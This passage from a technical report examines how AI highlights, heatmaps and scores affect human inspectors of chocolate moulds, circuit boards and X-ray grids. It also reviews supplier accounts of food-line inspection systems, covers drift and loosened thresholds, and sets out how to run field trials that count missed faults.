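Boxes therefore reduce errors on average unless more than about 55% of them are misplaced. In the experiment, 15 of 85 (18%) were misplaced, and people passed about 11% of the flagged faulty moulds when they saw boxes and 32% when they did not. The same calculation for Experiment 1 gives a break-even point of 58%.

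The break-even estimate is rough because individual results on misplaced boxes varied widely. The true average error rate on those boxes could plausibly lie ten points above or below 54.1%, and that alone puts the break-even point anywhere between about 47% and 68%. If the 7.8-point rise in errors on the AI's misses when boxes were available was real, including it would lower the break-even point to about 53%.

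The calculation also assumes that people would react to a misplaced box the same way however often they saw one. This is doubtful when half the boxes are wrong, because people would learn to discount them. Yeh and Wickens found that when marks became less reliable, they helped less but also drew less attention away from everything else. Close to the break-even point, the boxes might therefore stop affecting people's performance.

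The 55% break-even point is based on the number of errors, not their seriousness. Most of the remaining errors involve misplaced boxes. In Experiment 2, moulds with misplaced boxes made up 18% of the flagged faulty moulds but about 86% of those that people with boxes passed. If the software misplaces its highlights mainly on one dangerous type of fault, that fault can get through more often even when the average looks good.

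Suppose the AI correctly flags 1,000 faulty moulds, of which 950 have a fracture and 50 a plastic splinter. It misplaces the box on 5% of the fractures and 80% of the splinters, so fewer than 9% of all boxes are misplaced. If the error rates from Experiment 2 held for both faults, showing boxes would reduce the number of fractures people pass from 309 to 43, but increase the number of splinters they pass from 15 to 22. A plant would have to calculate m separately for each type of fault, and could then show boxes only for the types where they help.

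### How the experimental conditions may have biased the results

The participants were mostly students with no inspection experience. Boxes probably helped them more than they would help trained staff, who overlook fewer faults. In the luggage study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, red frames raised the students' detection score from 1.15 to 1.49, on a scale where 0 is guessing, but the screeners' score hardly changed (2.29 and 2.33). If an experienced inspector missed only 10% of fractures without boxes, a correct box could reduce misses by about 8 points instead of 31. If a misplaced box still increased misses by 25 points, the break-even point would fall from 55% to about 25%. Experience might also reduce the harm from misplaced boxes, since a trained inspector may find the unmarked fault anyway, so the net effect is uncertain.

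The one-hour laboratory sessions also differed from a factory shift. The participants risked nothing by letting a fault through, which could make them less thorough than a worker who is accountable for the result. But they were fresher than someone seven hours into a shift, and the experiments can't show which difference matters more.

Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, a far higher share than on most lines. People who expect a fault look harder for one and report it more readily. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the security writer Schneier quotes researchers who found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and that false reports increased when 98% of the images contained one. On a real line, people would probably miss a larger share of faults than in the experiments, with or without boxes, and give up more readily after seeing an empty box. Misplaced boxes may well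 do more harm than the 25 points measured here. The high fault rate does fit the review of pre-selected images, and Müller and colleagues add that faults can be frequent in food production.

The simulated AI produced false alarms and misses equally often, whereas developers usually tune real systems to produce more false alarms. Its errors were also unrelated to how visible the fault was. A real AI tends to miss the faint faults that people also overlook, so the participants probably caught more of the simulated AI's misses than inspectors would catch in a factory.

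The boxes were neater than most real highlights. They were all the same size, and each was either centred exactly on the fault or placed on a plainly sound bar well away from it. A blurred heatmap marks a location less precisely, so it would probably help less when correct, and it may distract less when misplaced. Müller and colleagues cite research on X-ray images in which a closed circle around a tumour improved detection inside it more than a broken outline did, but worsened detection outside it. A real misplaced highlight may also land on a reflection or a smear that looks like a fault. A worker who accepted it would be right to reject the mould, but for the wrong reason.

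The identical bars in Experiment 2 made identification easier than it is in a factory. Real chocolate has streaks and changes in gloss, so a box on a sound bar might lead people to mistake a harmless mark for a fault. The finding that false alarms did little harm is therefore the most likely to weaken outside the laboratory.

Each mould contained at most one small fault. Real moulds can have several faults at once, or a large one, such as a filling that shows through the coating of several bars. A large fault is easy to find, so a highlight can't help much with the search, but it could influence how severe the fault seems. Müller and Knoll studied this question later.

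The participants judged the whole mould, so blindly agreeing with a misplaced box would still have been correct. Loacker's line removes individual wafers. On such a line, a worker who trusted a misplaced box would throw away a good piece and send the faulty one on to the wrapping machine.

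## Other experiments on people inspecting with AI

The chocolate mould experiments compared AI advice that gave a verdict alone with advice that gave a verdict and a box. A plant that still inspects by eye also needs to know how well people do without AI.

### Inspecting by eye alone

Müller and colleagues used the blocks without AI in their first experiment to compare unaided inspection with both kinds of advice. People made fewer errors when the AI gave a verdict with boxes showing where to look than when they worked alone. The verdict by itself gave no measurable advantage, even though it was right for four moulds in five. Participants who saw only the verdict misjudged 14.3% of the moulds, so the unaided error rate was probably close to that.

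Two thirds of those moulds were faulty. On most lines faults are rare, and people then miss more of them, as the research quoted by Schneier found. One reason is that an inspector weighs how suspicious an item looks against how likely a fault is in the first place. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, treats each item as giving the inspector an impression of strength x. For sound items x varies around 0, and for faulty items around d, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The larger d is, the better the inspector can tell the two apart. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the inspector should reject an item when

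x > d/2 + (1/d) · ln( ((1 − f)/f) · (c_r/c_m) )

where f, c_r and c_m are the fault rate and the costs of a wrong rejection and an escape, as before. The table gives the results for an inspector with d = 3 who counts both errors as equally bad.

| Fault rate | Faulty items passed | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |

The inspector sees equally well in every row of the table. When only one item in a hundred is faulty, a suspicious mark is usually harmless, so an inspector who wants the fewest errors overall ignores many of them and passes half of the faulty items. If a missed fault costs 99 times as much as a wasted item, that cost offsets the rarity of faults, and the inspector should be as strict at a fault rate of 1% as the one in the table is at 50%.

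Real inspectors don't calculate thresholds, and they may also search less carefully when they rarely find anything, which lowers d itself. Explaining the consequences of a missed fault can make an inspector stricter, but someone who has stopped looking closely may need a break, better light or highlighting. However, Müller and colleagues cite research on alarms in which participants kept checking even when real faults were extremely rare.

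Experiments with AI have mostly used high fault rates, such as 50% in a test with luggage images and 14% in a test with circuit boards at Siemens. The Siemens test lasted at most 35 minutes, so it shows even less than the chocolate sessions about how attention declines over a shift.

### Reviewing 214 suggestions

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids* (Selmaier, Kunz and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which trained inspectors worked both with and without AI software that the researchers had developed. Scatter grids are parts of medical X-ray machines, made of fine strips that filter out stray radiation. Flaws in a grid can leave marks on patients' images, so inspectors look for them in a test image of each grid. Small defects are 2 to 8 pixels across in an image of 4248 by 3480 pixels, so each covers less than one part in 200,000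 of the image. The faults in the chocolate moulds were more than 100 times larger relative to the picture.

The software cuts the image into overlapping patches, scores how severe the defects in each patch are, and combines the scores where patches overlap. It then draws a box around any area that scores above a threshold. On 20 test images, it found 90% of the defects that a person had marked, but only about one box in four contained such a defect.

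In the trial, seven trained testers examined ten images with and without the software. Without it, they searched the whole image, and with it, they looked only at the areas it had marked and confirmed or rejected each one.

Unaided, the testers identified 20 critical defects. The software marked 214 areas, including all 20 of those defects. The testers confirmed 17 areas as defects and rejected 197. Three of the confirmed defects were new, but six of the rejected areas were defects the testers had judged critical when working unaided. The testers therefore found fewer defects by reviewing the software's suggestions than by searching without them.

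The improvement came from combining the two checks. Selmaier and colleagues counted a defect if testers identified it in either one, which gave 23 defects. They reported a gain of 13.4%, though 23 is 15% more than 20. The testers had to do the full unaided search as well as the review, so finding the extra defects took more work.

A plant that replaced the unaided search with a review of flagged areas would lose this gain. In the earlier calculation for 100,000 chocolate bars, the reviewer recognised 90% of the real faults among the flagged bars, but the testers confirmed only 14 of the 20 defects (70%) that they had identified unaided. At that rate, a reviewer would let about 31 faulty bars escape instead of 12. With only 20 defects, though, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

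Selmaier and colleagues suggest that the testers rejected the six defects because they were tired of making so many decisions. The rarity of defects could also explain the rejections. More than nine in ten suggestions seemed harmless to the testers, so they had good reason to expect the same of the next one. Nobody independently established which areas were truly defective, so the testers may also have been wrong the first time and right to reject some of the six.

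### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* reports a larger and better controlled test. In summer 2021, researchers from Zurich and Munich tested workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, using images of printed circuit boards from the factory's own products. All 56 available workers from one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged 13.8 years of work experience and knew the products.

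Each worker judged 200 images, 50 for each of four types of board. Of the boards, 28 were defective, with missing, wrong or faulty components. Every worker saw the AI's quality score, which ran from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly sound). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. According to the preprint of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, every worker also saw a reference picture of a sound board. About half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas where the AI suspected a defect.

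In this table, the last two columns are averages per worker calculated from the published percentages.

| Who decides | Balanced accuracy | Defect detection rate | Defective boards passed, of 28 | Sound boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

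The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether a score alone was better or worse than no AI.

Workers who saw only the score passed more defective boards and rejected more sound ones than the AI did. Workers with heatmaps passed as many defective boards as the AI but rejected fewer sound ones.

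The researchers emphasise that workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. But these figures are based on only five boards, because the AI judged the other 195 correctly. Most of the gain came from those 195 boards, where workers with only the score wrongly overruled the AI about 13 times each, and workers with heatmaps about three times.

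Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all of the AI's errors, including its two misses, so the two defective boards that the average worker passed must have been mostly ones the AI had correctly scored as suspicious. If the factory had rejected every board that either the AI or the worker rejected, it would have caught almost all 28 defective boards, but also rejected three or four sound boards per worker. That would be worthwhile for a dangerous defect but perhaps not for a cosmetic one. Workers might also check less carefully if they knew they could no longer clear a board the AI had rejected, so a plant would have to test the rule before relying on it.

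Two workers approved every board, and on a real line they would have passed every defective one. The researchers excluded them, which makes sense for measuring the effect of heatmaps, and report that their conclusions held when they included the two workers.

### Why the heatmaps did so well

People shown boxes in the second chocolate experiment passed 17% of the faulty moulds, while Siemens workers shown heatmaps passed 7% of the defective boards. Much of the difference probably comes from how accurate the AIs were. The Siemens AI judged 97.5% of the boards correctly, whereas the simulated chocolate AI gave the wrong verdict on 20% of the moulds and put the box in the wrong place on another 10%.

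In the second chocolate experiment, people made errors on 1.9% of the faulty moulds that the AI marked correctly and 50.9% of those it missed. At those rates, they would have passed about 5% of the faulty moulds instead of 17% if the AI had missed only 7% of them, as the Siemens AI did, and had never misplaced a box.

Heatmaps seem to have helped untrained people about as much as factory workers. When the researchers repeated the circuit board test with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and their defect detection rate by 11.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 11.0 for the factory workers. Experience therefore doesn't explain why heatmaps helped, though it may have helped workers recognise the AI's mistakes.

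The tasks also differed. The Siemens workers could compare each board with a reference picture, which makes it easier to notice a missing component. They saw a score rather than a plain "faulty" or "okay", so they could tell when a board was borderline. At most 26 of the pictures had a misplaced highlight, meaning that the AI correctly judged the board defective but highlighted a sound part of it. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about this kind of error, which caused the harm in the chocolate study.

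In a second experiment in the same paper, 113 radiologists used a weaker AI to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group saw the AI's score, and the other saw the score and a heatmap. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% and detected five of the seven diseased lungs. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, entirely because they made fewer errors on healthy patients. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased lungs.

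Heatmaps also made the radiologists generally more willing to agree with the AI. With heatmaps, they followed correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4% without) but overruled wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). If the second difference is real, heatmaps from a weaker AI lead people to accept more of its errors. The radiologists detected far more diseased lungs than the AI did, with or without heatmaps, so a hospital that let this AI decide alone would miss more disease.

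### Moulds with several faults

In the Siemens and chocolate experiments, one defect was enough reason to reject an item. Real moulds can contain several faults, and an AI may mark only some of them. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, a project description published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, the researchers predicted that people would rely too much on a highlight when the mould also contained other faults.

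Müller and three co-workers tested this prediction and presented the results at a conference in 2023. According to their summary, only a small subset of participants stopped searching for further faults once the AI had highlighted one. The summary doesn't include error rates, so it is unclear how many faults they missed.

Radiologists call a similar problem satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality may overlook a second. People gave up after a misplaced highlight because the box was empty and they distrusted the AI, whereas here they stop searching because a correct highlight has already led them to a defect.

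How much a missed second fault matters depends on what the line does with the result. If it discards the whole mould, one correctly marked fault is enough to remove both. At Loacker, the line removes individual wafers, so an unmarked faulty wafer in the same mould would go on to packing. In a plant that sorts goods by grade, an inspector who sees a marked scratch and stops looking might send the bar to the B-goods, although it also has a nut fragment and should have been rejected.

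### Judging how bad a fault is

In all of these experiments, people had to decide whether each item was faulty or sound. Müller and Knoll instead showed participants pictures of visibly faulty chocolate bars and asked them to keep or discard each one and rate how severe the fault was. In half the trials, a heatmap over the picture marked the areas that had led an AI to judge the chocolate faulty.

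Müller and Knoll expected the heatmaps to make people discard more chocolate. Overall, the heatmaps had no effect. However, people discarded more bars with a heatmap than without when a fault was large but inconspicuous, and fewer when it was smaller but more striking. These differences appeared only when participants relied entirely on the heatmap without inspecting the original picture.

A filling that shows faintly through the coating of half a bar is an identification problem. The flaw is not hard to find, so a highlight adds little to the search, but it is hard to decide whether the bar still meets the standard. A heatmap doesn't help with that decision, because its colours show which areas influenced the AI, not how much a customer would mind the flaw.

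The way heatmaps look may explain why severity judgements shifted in both directions. A heatmap turns a large, faint stain into a large, vivid patch, which makes it look worse. It covers a small, sharp flaw with a soft blob of colour, which can make it look milder. Müller and Knoll's conference abstract doesn't test this explanation, and it reports the direction of the shifts but not their size or the number of participants. It suggests that heatmaps can change judgements of severity, but by an unknown amount.

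This inconsistency is a problem for a manufacturer even when no verdict is plainly wrong, because one of two identical bars can be accepted and the other rejected depending on whether the inspector used the heatmap. An inexpensive safeguard may be to show the original picture first and the heatmap only on request, or to show the two side by side. Inspectors could also compare the bar with a set of reference pictures showing the mildest unacceptable example of each fault.

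The same effect may occur in medicine. Müller and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that marks on a breast X-ray can change readers' judgment of how critical an ambiguous spot is.

### When highlights help

Mixed results were common in Müller's systematic review of 68 user studies. Of these, 47 compared heatmaps with the same AI without heatmaps or with a similar baseline. Heatmaps helped in 26 of the 47, hurt in 14 and had no effect in 33. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They don't measure the size of the effects.

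When people had to judge an image, heatmaps helped only if the AI was right. The Siemens result, published after Müller's literature search, fits this pattern because the AI was right about nearly every board. In the chocolate study, the boxes also reduced errors only when they marked a real fault.

However, a correct AI was not enough. Heatmaps didn't help people recognise everyday objects, which is easy without them, and they rarely helped with hard distinctions. In one study, people guessing a person's age from a photograph already knew where to look, but they still had to judge how many years a highlighted wrinkle added. An inspector deciding how much filling may show through a coating has the same difficulty.

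Heatmaps often didn't help experts. In the medical studies, adding heatmaps to the AI usually didn't improve results, and in one case it led doctors to see disease in normal images. Specialists who classified sonar images of mines also did no better with heatmaps. In another study, people with heatmaps agreed more with the AI when it was unsure and less when it was confident, the opposite of what would be useful in a food plant.

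Heatmaps were most consistently useful for two other purposes, helping developers discover that an AI relied on the wrong cue and helping beginners learn to tell similar categories apart. In the learning studies, people saw heatmaps as feedback during training and later classified images more accurately in a test. A food plant could try training new inspectors this way, using pictures with known faults and checked heatmaps, even if it never shows heatmaps on the line.

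The evidence has gaps that matter for factories. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the field. Just over half reported statistical tests. Müller also notes that automated scores for heatmaps typically disagree with how well people perform with them, so a heatmap can pass a deletion test and still fail to help an inspector.

People's opinions can't replace such tests, because Müller found that heatmaps often raised trust in the AI without improving how well people and the AI performed together. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from seven scenarios, one of which used a circuit board heatmap from the Siemens research. Adding a text explanation written by a language model raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and of trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the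 least experience of such displays gained the most.

The participants didn't inspect any boards, so their ratings can't show whether the explanations would help anyone catch a defect. An explanation that makes a misplaced highlight sound reasonable could increase both trust and omission errors. To find out, a plant would have to mix known faulty pieces into its inspectors' normal work and count how many they pass with and without the explanation.

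## Reports from working production lines

The people who built or sold the equipment wrote the main accounts of four installations that inspect pralines, frozen cakes, cheese wheels and sealed food packs. Only the account of the sealed packs includes the number of faults that got through.

### Pralines at Fraunhofer IVV

In 2024, Fraunhofer IVV fitted webcams and lamps at several points along an existing praline line and trained models to classify the pictures. The line is in the institute's own chocolate pilot plant, not a commercial factory. An industry association for food technology and packaging funded the work.

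The cameras photograph finished and half-finished products. The operator sees the picture, the type of fault and a suggested repair on a phone, a tablet or a screen beside the machine, and acts on this information.

Rothkopf and Oehm, two of the developers of the praline inspection system, report that it is 91% to 98% accurate. They don't give the fault rate, and if 2% to 9% of the pralines were faulty, a system that never raised an alarm would be just as accurate. They write that setting up the system takes no longer than training a new employee, but they don't say how long that training takes.

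### Frozen cakes at Coppenrath & Wiese

Coppenrath & Wiese, a German maker of frozen cakes and desserts, now checks every product instead of samples, according to the Siemens brochure *Vom Stichprobenprinzip zur 100%-Qualität* ("From sampling to 100% quality", 2026). Its inspection software runs on computers close to the machines and combines fixed image-processing rules with AI. For baked goods, Siemens lists checks of shape, baking colour, surface faults, foreign objects and the position of decorations or toppings.

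The results are used to adjust the process, rate quality and raise alarms. Siemens doesn't explain who responds to an alarm or whether the line removes faulty cakes automatically.

The only account of this bakery installation comes from its supplier, Siemens, which reports less waste, steadier processes and higher quality but gives no figures. Siemens quotes nobody from the bakery and includes a disclaimer that the features described may not always apply in a particular case.

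"Less waste" is also ambiguous, because a line throws away fewer cakes if it bakes fewer faulty ones or if inspection misses more of the faulty ones. In their review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection*, Xu and Lu (2026) make this point about inspection generally and recommend measuring waste and missed defects separately.

### Cheese wheels at Baldauf

The dairy Gebr. Baldauf, in the Allgäu region of southern Germany, matures its cheese for up to 14 months. A robot built by a Swiss company moves through the cellar and treats the wheels three at a time, brushing them and applying a care fluid. Before each treatment, a line-scan camera, which builds up a picture line by line, photographs the three wheels. A central computer classifies the pictures. The robot's position identifies each wheel, so the dairy can look up its record in the warehouse software.

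Eberle, which developed the inspection system, says staff use the results to change how the robot treats a wheel. A miss is less final here than on a packing line, because the robot photographs the same wheel again before its next treatment, and a mould patch that the software overlooked will usually have grown by then.

Eberle reports that the system, in operation since December 2024, has reduced manual work and waste and made inspections more frequent, but doesn't say by how much. A comparison with the earlier method might be impossible, because Eberle says that staff could never inspect thousands of wheels. MVTec, which supplies the image software, describes the monitoring as fully automated in *Revolutionizing Cheese Production with AI and Machine Vision* (2026), but Eberle still lists fully automated inspection as a goal. Both accounts come from suppliers, and neither quotes the dairy.

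### Sealed packs on a TAVIL line

Banús, Boada and colleagues (2021) give much more detail in *Deep learning for the quality control of thermoforming food packages*. They work at the University of Girona in Spain and at TAVIL, which builds packing machines. They don't name the food company.

The system checks the seals of film-sealed plastic packs. Two infrared cameras photograph the packs from above while a lamp shines through them from below, and a third camera checks the printing, date and lot number. A neural network assesses the seal, and a controller signals to the rejection device which packs to remove.

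The researchers defined a fault by watching the employees who inspected the packs. The employees rejected a pack if a bubble or a large piece of food crossed the seal, or if food near the seal looked unpleasant. They accepted moisture, machine marks and small crumbs that didn't cross the seal.

At first the network checked only the top seal, and hand-written rules checked the rest. In an hour of production, this version rejected 32 packs, of which 20 were sound. When the network checked the whole seal, only 1 of 22 rejected packs was sound. The two versions ran at different times, so changes in production may explain some of the improvement. Banús and colleagues didn't measure how many faults the employees had missed.

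| | Pralines | Cakes | Cheese | Sealed packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the account | Developers | Supplier | Suppliers | University and machine maker |
| Published result | 91–98% accuracy | "Less waste" | "Less waste" | Full counts |
| Fault rate | Missing | Missing | Missing | 0.6% to 4.9% |
| Misses | Missing | Missing | Missing | 4 of 269 faulty packs |
| False alarms | Missing | Missing | Missing | 18 of 13,491 sound packs |
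| Test length | Missing | Missing | Missing | 5.5 hours |
| Comparison with staff | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The counts for the sealed packs come from three test runs of the final version.

### What "99.93%" means

Banús and colleagues conclude that their system will detect "at least 99.93%" of sealing defects in any production. Their own counts don't support this.

| Test run | Packs | Faulty | Missed | False alarms | Faulty packs caught |
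|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 2,880 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 95.5% |
| 150 minutes, normal production | 6,576 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 105 minutes, with machine problems | 4,304 | 209 | 3 | 13 | 98.6% |

In the third run, the system missed 3 of the 209 faulty packs, or about 1 in 70, which Xu and Lu report as a catch rate of 98.56%. The headline figure of 99.93% is higher because it measures the 3 misses against all 4,304 packs, most of which had no fault to detect. It implies a miss rate of about 1 in 1,400.

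The published method would make any system look good. In the second run, 38 of 6,576 packs (0.58%) were faulty. A line with no inspection would have missed all 38, yet the method would have given it a defect detection rate of 99.42%.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. Over the three runs, the system missed 4 of 269 faulty packs, which fits a true miss rate of about 0.4% to 3.8%. The article also doesn't explain how the researchers found the missed packs. If they looked through the stored pictures, they could not have found faults that the cameras failed to record.

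Xu and Lu point out that a seal can look irregular and still hold, so a plant trying to prevent spoilage has to compare the camera's results with those of a leak test.

About 0.07% of the 4,085 packs that the system passed in the third run were faulty, and this is the share that matters to the customer. At that rate, roughly 14 faulty packs would leave the line in an eight-hour shift with machine problems. In normal production, the same system let no faulty packs through in two and a half hours, mainly because there were far fewer to miss.

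### What a plant gains besides rejection

Sampling can take a long time to reveal a rare fault. If one chocolate bar in a thousand has a damaged corner, an hourly sample of 50 bars has about a 5% chance of including one, so the plant would need about 20 hours on average to find the problem. The system at Loacker can inspect 54 bars a second. At that speed, it would photograph a damaged bar about every 19 seconds.

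Checking every item also produces a record that can help staff find what is causing a fault. If it keeps appearing in one cavity, that suggests a damaged mould, while the same fault across all cavities suggests a problem with the chocolate, the dosing or the temperature.

Fraunhofer IVV's system also links each type of fault to a likely cause and a repair, which can prevent faults rather than only remove faulty products. But a wrong diagnosis can do damage if it leads the operator to change a correct setting. Xu and Lu warn that the same visible deviation can come from forming, baking, handling or the camera, so staff need information about the process as well as the picture. A successful repair can also change how sound products look, so the model may need retesting.

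### Drift and dirty lenses

Drift is a fall in accuracy that occurs when products, lighting or equipment change after training. In DairyReporter's *Is AI vision worth the hype?* (2026), Yuegang Zhao of KPM Analytics, which sells inspection systems, says that lighting, condensation and large differences between raw-material suppliers can affect a model and make retraining necessary. Gathering the initial training samples can take months, and an expert has to keep monitoring the system afterwards. Zhao names no plant where this happened, but a company that sells these systems has little reason to exaggerate their problems.

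Measured examples come from smaller tests. Xu and Lu cite a low-cost fruit grader that correctly classified 99.2% of apples and 98.6% of bananas in test pictures, but 96.7% and 93.8% on live fruit, so errors roughly quadrupled. They attribute the change to the conditions under which the camera took the pictures.

Drift can go unnoticed because the model keeps giving verdicts as usual. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) calls this silent degradation and discusses a common remedy, which is to retrain the model regularly on recent production pictures that it has labelled itself. If the model has begun to pass a new kind of crack, it will label those pictures "sound", and retraining will reinforce the mistake. The proposed safeguard discards pictures the model labelled with low confidence, then those that differ too much from the original training pictures. A confident mistake on a familiar-looking product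 could still get through both filters.

A dirty lens causes similar errors but needs a different remedy. The overall detection score may not reveal the problem. In the cracker test by Piovano and colleagues, false alarms rose under simulated disturbances while that score barely changed. Photographing a reference card with known colours and sharp edges at the start of each shift shows whether the picture has changed. If the card looks blurred, someone should clean the lens, because retraining can't restore detail that the camera no longer records.

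### Thresholds loosened to reduce waste

Drift can also lead staff to make the inspection less strict. When a system starts rejecting sound products, the reject bin fills up and staff notice. The quickest way to stop this is to lower the threshold *t*, but the system then passes more faulty products, which are much harder to notice.

In the run of 100,000 chocolate bars used earlier, the AI catches 98% of the 100 faulty bars and flags 1% of the sound ones. Suppose that the scores of sound and faulty bars follow bell curves of equal width, and that a new cocoa blend makes sound bars look slightly more suspicious, lowering their scores by half a standard deviation, while the scores of faulty bars stay the same. False alarms rise from 999 to about 3,390. If staff lower the threshold until the line again rejects 1% of the sound bars, the AI catches only 94% of the faulty ones, so 6 escape instead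 of 2.

Changing the threshold is easy on some systems. The profile of Bi-Ber in sweets processing presents it as an advantage that users can set the tolerance limit during production and decide how uniform the chocolates must be. Siemens likewise advertises that staff can adapt its software without specialist knowledge. That helps when a product changes, but a shift under pressure to cut waste can also loosen the inspection. Xu and Lu recommend recording which threshold was in force together with the rejection and escape figures. A plant could also require someone outside the shift to rerun a fixed set of faulty pieces before approving each change.

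### Faulty products that the line fails to remove

A faulty product can still reach the customer even when the detector identifies it correctly. Sealed packs in the TAVIL system move at 0.7 metres a second, so if the signal reaches the rejection device a tenth of a second late, the faulty pack has moved another 7 cm. Where products lie close together, the device may remove a neighbouring pack instead.

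A low average processing time doesn't prevent this, because a single slow picture can cause it. Speeds measured in a laboratory can also differ greatly from speeds on the line. Xu and Lu describe a tea impurity detector that processed about 341 pictures a second in a benchmark and 11 a second on the small computer at the production station.

Products can also slip on the belt, lose their place in the sequence when the belt stops, or bounce back after the device has pushed them off. Xu and Lu list such problems among the points to test, but don't report any actual incidents.

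A sorter can have a high published precision and still leave many defective items in the product. For a walnut sorter that used air jets, the reported ejection precision was the share of accepted nuts that were sound, not the share of bad nuts that the jets removed. If 50 of 1,000 nuts are bad and the jets remove only half of them, 97.4% of the accepted nuts are still sound.

### Loss of inspectors' skill

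When an AI takes over inspection, workers see fewer faults and may become worse at recognising them. The accounts of the four installations include no test of inspectors before and after the change, so they can't show whether this happened.

Inspectors' skill still matters when a camera fails and people have to take over, and when someone has to label pictures for retraining. Fraunhofer IVV describes its system as support for staff of any experience level. A newcomer may well repair a familiar fault faster with its help, but is less likely to notice when the suggested repair is wrong. Regular sessions in which inspectors check a tray of known faults without the AI would keep them in practice and show whether their results are declining.

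### How to run a field trial

A field trial has to measure the whole system, from the camera to the reject bin. Xu and Lu suggest starting in shadow mode to estimate the fault rate and set the threshold. The plant should then keep that threshold unchanged and collect new data for the trial, because a threshold looks better on the products used to choose it.

When natural faults are rare, waiting for them takes too long, so the plant has to put known faulty pieces on the line to test the system. It should number each piece, record its fault and position, and place it among normal products without telling the inspectors. Someone then checks past the rejection device whether the piece is gone. Any piece still on the belt counts as a miss, even if the camera never photographed it or the AI flagged it. The plant must recover every piece before the products leave the building.

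**Rechecks of passed items.** Planted pieces test only for faults that staff anticipated. To find others, someone has to examine a random sample of the items the AI passed. The software in *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* sends inspectors every flagged image and 10% of those it rated normal. Its developers feared that inspectors who saw only flagged images would tend to approve every flag. The images rated normal also give inspectors a chance to find faults the software missed.

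The number of misses can then be estimated as

misses ≈ k / (r · s)

where k is the number of faulty items found in the recheck, r the share of passed items that the plant rechecked, and s the share of faults that the checker recognises. Suppose the AI caught 180 faulty items, and a checker who recognises 90% of faults finds 2 more in a tenth of the passed items. The AI then missed about 2 / (0.1 · 0.9) ≈ 22 items, a miss rate of 22 / 202, or 11%. With only two finds, however, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 80. In the chocolate example, where only 2 of the 98,903 passed bars are faulty, a recheck of 1,000 bars would find nothing about 98% of the time. Rechecks are therefore good at revealing a serious, unexpected problem but poor at measuring a low miss rate, which is why a trial needs planted pieces as well.

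**Results by fault type and shift.** A good average can hide a fault that the AI almost always misses, or poor results on a night shift with a dirty lens. Reporting results for each fault type and shift takes many more pieces. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1% takes 299 pieces without a miss, so six fault types on three shifts would need 5,382. A plant could instead test 59 pieces in each group, or 1,062 in all. If the system misses none, each group's miss rate is below 5% at the same confidence level, and pooling the shifts lowers the limit for each fault type to about 1.7%. The plant should also spread the pieces over several days and production batches, because these calculations assume that the pieces are independent.

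An AI that misses 5% of faults may still do much better than the people it replaces. In a test on cod fillets that Xu and Lu describe, software found 73% of parasitic worms, while manual inspection found about 50%. They caution that this was not a randomised comparison on matched fillets.

Comparing people and cameras at line speed is difficult. One of the two commercial poultry plants in *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis* (2026) processes 15,000 birds an hour, which would leave an inspector about a quarter of a second for each. Researchers therefore often ask people to judge stored pictures instead. But *Opportunities for Regulatory Authorities to Assess Animal-Based Measures at the Slaughterhouse* (2023) reports that observers' assessments of tail injuries on pictures and in the slaughterhouse agreed for 188 of 218 tails, or 86%. A camera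 that matches people's judgments of pictures may therefore still differ from their judgments at the line.

A plant can instead have each method check the other's work. *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* (2009) describes a four-day trial of this with bottles of glucose solution. In one half, a machine sorted the bottles, and skilled workers rechecked both the passed and the rejected bottles. In the other, the workers inspected first, the machine rechecked the bottles they had passed, and the workers confirmed anything it rejected. This reveals particles that one method missed and the other caught, but not particles that both missed, so this kind of trial would need planted pieces too.

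To find out whether the AI improves production, a plant can alternate the old and new inspection in randomly chosen blocks of time. Comparing the month before installation with the month after would mix the effect of the AI with the effects of changes in suppliers, season, staff and line speed. In each block, the plant should record the number of faulty items accepted, the number of sound items rejected, and the hours of labour and downtime. Xu and Lu add that a short pilot without an incident can't show that the AI will prevent recalls. Recalls are so rare that a few weeks without one is weak evidence.

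## What recall records show about missed faults

A single plant recalls its products too rarely to learn much from its own record. National regulators list the recalls of many companies, and these lists show which faults got past every check and reached the shops. Companies usually recall a product because it could harm someone, so most entries concern safety faults. Faults like the cracked chocolate and over-baked crackers in the detector tests hardly appear.

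### How many recalls involve labels, foreign objects or packs

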